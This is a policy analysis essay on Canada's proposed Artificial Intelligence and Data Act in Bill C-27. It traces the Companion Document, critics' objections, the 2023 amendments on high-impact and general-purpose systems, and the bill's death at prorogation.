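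To convict a firm of a regulatory offence, prosecutors would not have had to show that it meant to break the rules, but the firm could have avoided conviction by showing that it had taken due care. ISED's example of such an offence was a firm that still refuses to meet an obligation after receiving a ministerial order. The bill did not allow both an administrative penalty and a prosecution for the same act.

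The three crimes applied to any AI system, not only to high-impact ones:

- possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system, knowing or believing that it came from an offence, such as the theft of a database;
- making a system available without lawful excuse, knowing that it is likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or being reckless about this, where it does cause such harm or damage;
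- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, where it does cause that loss.

ISED described these as crimes of "knowing or intentional behaviour". This is slightly too narrow, because the second also covers recklessness. A person who sees the danger and releases the system anyway can be guilty without wanting anyone to get hurt. Police would have investigated these crimes, and ISED said the minister could not use regulatory powers to investigate them.

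### A regulator inside the industry department

ISED's mandate includes making Canadian industry more productive and competitive. Under AIDA, the same department would also have regulated part of that industry. The United States ended a similar arrangement in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate agency.

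ISED presented the AI and Data Commissioner as a partial answer. The Commissioner would have built up expertise, coordinated with other regulators and studied the wider effects of AI. Defining the role in statute would have separated this work from the rest of the department. But the bill allowed the minister to designate a senior departmental official as Commissioner and did not require it. The Commissioner would have had no fixed term and only the powers the minister chose to delegate. Tessono and colleagues argued that this left the Commissioner unable to oversee the industry independently.

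The government separated these functions in the privacy part of Bill C-27. Charland and colleagues explain that the Privacy Commissioner would have investigated and recommended penalties, while a tribunal would have decided whether to impose them and heard appeals. Tribunal members would have served fixed terms, and cabinet could have removed them only for cause, but the tribunal would have had no jurisdiction over AIDA.

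Sookman shared the worry of the MP who had called the minister "judge, jury and executioner", and added that the bill had no mechanism for appealing the minister's orders. Cabinet could, however, have created appeals against AMPs by regulation, and a business could have asked the Federal Court for judicial review of an order. The court would normally consider whether the decision was lawful, fair and reasonable, not whether it was the best one. Judicial review is therefore a weaker protection than a full appeal, particularly for a business that must withdraw its main product at once.

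ISED replied that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so decisions about enforcement would shape policy. It said policy and enforcement therefore had to work closely together in the early years, under the minister's direction. It also stressed that the minister would have no say in whom to prosecute and could only refer cases to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, an independent body that would decide whether a prosecution was in the public interest.

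The argument about policy is partly persuasive, because officials who see how a new rule fails in practice are well placed to improve it. But it supports only a temporary arrangement, and neither the bill nor the paper said when the early years would end or required a review of the structure. Officials could also cooperate closely without one minister directing both functions.

Independent prosecutors would have limited the minister's control only over prosecutions. The minister would still have controlled demands for records, audits, orders to change or stop using a system, and the publication of breaches, and regulations could have added control over AMPs. Independent prosecutors also could have done little if the minister chose not to act, because evidence of a regulatory breach would usually have come from records and audits that only the minister could order. A minister reluctant to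 embarrass a promising Canadian company could have chosen not to order them. A department that promotes an industry may be more likely to be too lenient than to exercise the excessive power over business that worried Sookman.

### What "appropriate" would have meant

Sookman also complained that the paper's repeated promises of "appropriate" measures, "appropriate" accountability and "proportionate" monitoring told readers little about the eventual rules. He summed up ISED's message as "trust us". HR Insider's *ISED Releases Companion To Proposed AI Law*, a bulletin by lawyers at the firm McMillan, likewise found no specific measures in either the bill or the paper. That criticism is a little harsh, since ISED gave thirteen sample measures, but none was binding and most left the difficult judgement to the business.

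ISED would have required, for example, a level of interpretability "appropriate to the context". A bank could not tell from this whether to buy a simple credit model that its staff can explain or a more accurate one that they cannot. The McMillan lawyers noted that it is often difficult to tell whether a system is biased when nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. ISED did not say whether testing the outputs would be enough or whether the bank would have to avoid such systems.

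AIDA's requirements had to be somewhat flexible. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first needs closer supervision than one that sorts job applications, so a single detailed rule would suit one of them badly. Canadian law often relies on general standards such as reasonable care, but courts have clarified those standards over generations of cases. AIDA had no such case law, and businesses would have struggled to use its due diligence defence without a clearer idea of what diligence required. ISED expected regulations based on international standards to supply the detail before the duties took effect. McCarthy Tétrault still found it "alarming" that the government would commit to such large fines before businesses knew which systems the law covered or what it required of them.

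## What part did the document play before the bill died?

Some readers of the Companion Document were less alarmed than McCarthy Tétrault. The warmest response was *Canada's Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act is a Welcome Step*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in the same week as the document. The institute, which runs an AI certification programme, praised ISED for emphasising standards and certification, promising to work with other countries and the AI field, and explaining the penalties. It thought this explanation would ease many organisations' worries. It also wanted clearer rules on when certification would create a presumption that a business had met some of AIDA's requirements. The institute had an interest in such rules because they would have brought certifiers more work.

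The law firms were more guarded. McMillan saw "greater clarity" on high-impact systems but noted that ISED still gave no precise definition. Dentons also found the paper helpful on that point but observed that ISED had not explained how AIDA would work alongside provincial regulation or any future provincial AI law. DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) called the planned wait until at least 2025 "an incredibly long time" given how quickly AI was developing.

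### Alignment with three different systems

In AGORA's copy of the document, ISED wrote that AIDA's approach and key definitions were designed to "reflect and align with evolving international norms". It named the EU's AI Act, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also promised to align approaches with the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

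Sookman replied that the EU, the US and the UK had taken "dramatically different approaches". The EU was writing prescriptive rules for defined categories of system and relying heavily on its existing product safety regimes. The US federal approach was voluntary, and the British government planned to coordinate existing regulators. AIDA would have put a single department in charge, and Sookman thought its structure resembled none of the others.

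ISED could fairly claim to share principles with the EU, since both proposed heavier duties for riskier systems. But a company that sells the same hiring software in Toronto and Berlin needs to know whether both laws cover it and whether one set of tests and records will satisfy both. On those questions, ISED could say only that it intended to write compatible regulations.

Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, conceded to the Industry committee in November 2023 that no international consensus on key concepts had formed when he introduced AIDA. He proposed a new definition of an AI system, closer to the OECD's latest wording, although ISED had cited the old definition in March as an example of alignment. The OECD had revised its own definition in the meantime, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other, but they suggest that businesses could not have relied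 much on the March assurance.

### Consultation after the vote

The consultation ISED promised would have begun only after Royal Assent. As Sookman objected, that would have been too late to change the law's basic structure, including who would enforce it.

Scassa contrasted AIDA with the 2000 privacy statute, which Parliament built around a model code developed through a long consultation with many groups. She recommended that Canada scrap AIDA and begin with a proper consultation on how to regulate AI.

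ISED had held 30 round tables with 580 participants in 2018, but these concerned the digital economy in general and took place four years before any federal bill dealt with AI. After introducing Bill C-27, it held many private consultations. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, counted more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill, of which nine (about 3%) were with civil society. The count covers the privacy parts of the bill as well as AIDA, and it does not measure how much any meeting influenced the text. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the "open and transparent" process that ISED described in the Companion Document. Invited groups could try to shape the bill itself, while most others would have had to wait for the regulations.

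### Second reading

The paper had little visible effect on the bill's harshest critics in the House. On 20 April 2023, more than five weeks after ISED published it, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner called on the government to shelve AIDA. She did not mention the paper in her speech, which appears in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. She argued that ChatGPT had made the bill obsolete, and compared it to a law for "scribes and calligraphers" written just as the printing press arrived. She wanted Parliament to educate itself, set principles for Canada's approach and direct the government to follow them.

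Rempel Garner also complained that final regulations would emerge only "years from now". The bill contained no such timetable, so this objection probably came, directly or indirectly, from ISED's paper. Her case partly resembled ISED's, since she warned that rigid definitions would soon be out of date and wanted a fast, flexible approach. But she wanted the rules adapted through open debate in Parliament, whereas ISED would have left this to cabinet and the Minister. Starting again would also have taken time, and she did not explain how it would produce binding rules sooner.

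The House approved the bill in principle four days later and decided separately on AIDA. One of the day's two recorded votes was 205 to 109, with the Liberals, New Democrats, Bloc Québécois and Greens in favour and the Conservatives against (proceedings and vote record, openparliament.ca).

The Conservatives then tried, without success, to separate AIDA from the privacy reforms. In remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, Rick Perkins supported a motion to split the bill in three, arguing that it "really is three separate bills". When the House debated a split in November 2023, Conservatives called the AI part weak and outdated and warned that it could delay the privacy reforms, according to a summary on openparliament.ca (2023).

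### The Minister's promise of amendments

Champagne opened the Industry committee's hearings on 26 September 2023 by promising amendments. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he defends the idea behind AIDA by arguing that the privacy statute of 2000 was still useful after two decades because it set out broad principles. He warned that a more prescriptive law might be obsolete within five years. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, welcomed many of the promised changes but said they were "not real to me" until they had survived legal analysis and a vote.

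Two days later, the committee passed a motion asking for the drafts. On 3 October, Champagne sent an overview. Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*, reported that the rules would cover tools used in health care, policing, justice and employment, along with search and content moderation. Walsh, writing for Gowling WLG, thought the changes would greatly expand AIDA's reach. He also noted that businesses would no longer have a general duty to assess whether their systems were high-impact.

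The full text took another eight weeks, so several witnesses had to comment on a summary. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 096* (2023) records the testimony of one of them, technology lawyer Alexander Jarvie, on 9 November. He thought the proposed definition of an AI system used the word "inference" poorly, but added that the committee did not yet have the final wording. The committee's *Evidence, Number 099* (2023) records that Perkins asked on 28 November where the amendments were. Champagne's letter containing them is dated the same day. Sookman testified at that meeting that AIDA was still "unintelligible", because even the earlier letter gave no criteria or guiding principles.

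### From four classes to seven

In the letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry said the amendments built on AIDA's core framework "as laid out in the Companion Document". The main change was a schedule to the Act listing seven classes of high-impact use. Five of them developed the four classes in the Companion Document.

| Companion Document, March 2023 | Proposed schedule, November 2023 | Main difference |
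|---|---|---|
| Screening for employment | 1. Employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion, training and dismissal | Reaches beyond access to a job |
| Screening for services, such as credit | 2. Decisions on whether to provide a service, its type or cost, and whom to serve first | Adds price and priority |
| Biometric identification and inference | 3. Biometric identification, except to authenticate people with their consent; assessment of behaviour or state of mind | Leaves out consensual authentication and some inferences |
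| Influence on human behaviour at scale | 4. Moderating or ranking content on online communications platforms | Names particular functions |
| Systems critical to health and safety | 5. Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Leaves out self-driving vehicles |
| No equivalent | 6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about people in proceedings before them | New |
| No equivalent | 7. Tools that help police and other peace officers enforce the law | New |

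Some of the changes narrowed the bill. In March, ISED's biometric class covered predictions about people's "characteristics", but the November schedule mentioned only behaviour and state of mind. It might therefore have excluded software that guesses a shopper's age or ethnicity from a camera image, which the March description would have covered. ISED's third class could have included a film recommendation system, but the new fourth class named search engines and social media, so a film service might have fallen outside it. Champagne had told the committee in September that he was not interested in the films or music people chose.

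The fifth class partly addressed the complaint that ISED had chosen areas that other laws already regulated. It excluded medical devices because Health Canada assessed them before sale, but it still covered triage systems and online health advice. Self-driving vehicles were also no longer on the list. In March 2026 testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness observed that the classes mainly concerned decisions about people, although AI in factories and other industrial settings can also be dangerous. ISED's original health and safety class came closer to covering those risks because it mentioned systems that act on sensor data.

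The classes for courts and police went beyond the paper's list. They would not have brought government institutions under AIDA, but Champagne confirmed that the Act would apply to companies that supplied those institutions with high-impact systems in interprovincial or international trade. These companies would have had to check the systems for bias and tell police how to use them properly.

### What happened to the seven factors

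The schedule gave businesses much more certainty, but it also changed the test. A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a listed class. In March, ISED had proposed considering unintended consequences too. Under the amendments, a developer would have had to assess other foreseeable uses only once an intended use had made the system high-impact. A company could therefore have had some reason to describe its product's purpose narrowly, though the separate rules for general-purpose systems would have covered some of these products.

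Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, but it would have had to consider the severity and extent of possible harm, the effects on human rights, who might suffer, and whether another law already dealt adequately with the risk. All of these resemble factors in the paper, though their role had changed. Champagne added harms to society, which critics had found missing. The Act itself would now have contained criteria, which partly met Liauw and Krishnamurthy's request.

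François Joli-Cœur, a lawyer at BLG, wanted to use such criteria to judge individual systems as well. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a list alone could capture too many moderate-risk systems, and proposed combining it with a test of the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a program that suggests training courses to staff would fall in the employment class even if a bad suggestion did little harm. Champagne answered that the duties would depend on the level of risk, so a low-risk use would need only minimal measures. But the business would still have had to keep records and set up an accountability framework, while Joli-Cœur's test could have exempted it from both duties.

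The list also differed from the EU's in what it allowed. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, Tessono pointed out that European legislators had named uses they considered unacceptable, such as social scoring, emotion recognition and facial recognition databases built from images scraped from the internet. The amendments had no comparable list. In Canada, emotion recognition would have fallen under the third class, as an assessment of someone's state of mind. A business could have offered it after taking the required precautions.

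### New duties for the researcher, Firm A and Firm B

The amendments would have replaced the four regulated activities with duties for those who supply a machine learning model, make a system available or run one. Businesses would have had to show compliance only when they put a model or system on the market or into use. This would have written into the bill much of ISED's assurance that research was not itself a regulated activity.

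In ISED's example of the university researcher and two firms, a model alone carried no obligations. But under the proposed text, anyone who supplied a model for use in a high-impact system, in interprovincial or international trade, would have had to take measures on training data and bias and write a "model card" describing the model. A researcher who shared a model outside such trade would probably still have been exempt.

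Firm A, which turns the model into a product, would have had to ensure that someone had taken those measures and prepared a model card, even if AIDA had not applied to the researcher. That might have been difficult with a freely published model whose creator had kept poor records of the training data. Firm A would also have had to test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight, show that the system worked reliably in adverse conditions and write a manual. Most of these requirements turned the paper's principles and sample measures into proposed law.

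Firm B, which runs the product, would have had to oversee it, test its own safeguards and give users a way to comment on its performance. The duty to report harm changed the most. The amendments gave it to the operator alone and raised the threshold from material to serious harm, but made the consequences stricter. If the system had caused serious harm, or if Firm B's safeguards could not adequately reduce the risk of such harm, the firm would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the system until it had fixed the problem. Champagne wrote that this included near misses, where people had escaped serious harm only by luck or outside intervention.

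Both firms would also have needed a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training and the management of risks and data. The framework would have reflected the size of each business, as ISED had promised small firms in March.

### General-purpose systems

ISED had discussed general-purpose systems only briefly in March. The amendments defined them as systems designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some nobody considered during development.

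Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess its foreseeable adverse impacts, reduce the risks, test the safeguards and allow for human oversight. A qualified third party would then have checked whether the developer had complied. The amendments did not require this outside assessment for high-impact systems, so software used to select job applicants might not have needed one, even though a writing assistant would have. If a system belonged to both categories, both sets of duties would have applied.

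Two of the proposals had no real precedent in the Companion Document. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. Champagne chose this standard because watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the output, was not yet reliable. The operator of any AI system that people might mistake for a human would have had to ensure that the system promptly identified itself as AI. This rule would have applied even to systems that were neither high-impact nor general-purpose.

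Joli-Cœur doubted that the law needed special rules for general-purpose systems. These systems do not all pose the same risk, and he feared that singling out one type of technology would make the Act obsolete sooner. He preferred to regulate them as high-impact systems when they met the criteria, which was roughly the approach ISED's paper had taken.

### A stronger Commissioner

Jarvie cited the Companion Document's defence of a departmental regulator, but argued that AIDA left so much to regulations that it needed an independent Commissioner to make up for the lack of parliamentary oversight.

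Champagne took a middle course. He wrote that ISED had already planned a Commissioner's office separate from the department's other work, and that the amendments would "entrench this clarified role in statute". The amendments would have gone further than the paper by transferring the Minister's investigative powers to the Commissioner, who could have ordered audits, entered premises, copied data and tested systems. The Commissioner would also have exchanged information with other regulators and published an annual report. In March, ISED had expected the Commissioner to begin with education and assistance and take on enforcement gradually.

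The Commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the Minister would have kept the power to order businesses to correct problems. A minister could no longer have protected a favoured company by declining to investigate it, but could still have declined to act on the Commissioner's findings.

### Prorogation and the explanations for it all

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ended every unfinished government bill. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists the bill's last status as under consideration in committee, where it had been for more than 20 months. It had not reached the report stage, third reading or the Senate.

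Prorogation ended the bill but does not explain why it had got no further by then. Some critics think the lack of public consultation and ISED's double role as promoter and regulator of AI provoked so much opposition that the bill stalled. The opposition was broad. By April 2024, the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce had both called for more consultation before Parliament passed AIDA. But opponents who agree on a delay may want very different laws, and the parties that voted for the bill at second reading had enough seats to pass it.

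Others point to the decision to put privacy and AI in one bill. A group that wrote to Champagne in April 2024 called the committee's study of AIDA hasty and confusing, but did not blame the committee, which had to examine two complicated subjects at once. The amendments added to its work. In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, Conservative MP Brad Vis pressed officials on which department had written the schedule of high-impact systems. Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, answered that the justice and industry departments had drafted the amendments together.

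The government's timing probably mattered at least as much. ISED had four classes and seven factors ready in March 2023, but published them in a paper that Parliament could not amend or adopt. The committee received a legal text based on them more than eight months later, after it had heard two months of testimony. Receiving this text earlier would have given the committee more time to examine the rules it was supposed to approve, though it might not have saved the bill.

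The Canadian government did not return to a general AI statute. In June 2026, it published a strategy called "AI for All". It has also put forward a privacy bill and Bill C-34, which covers chatbots and online safety, and has proposed a digital safety regulator.
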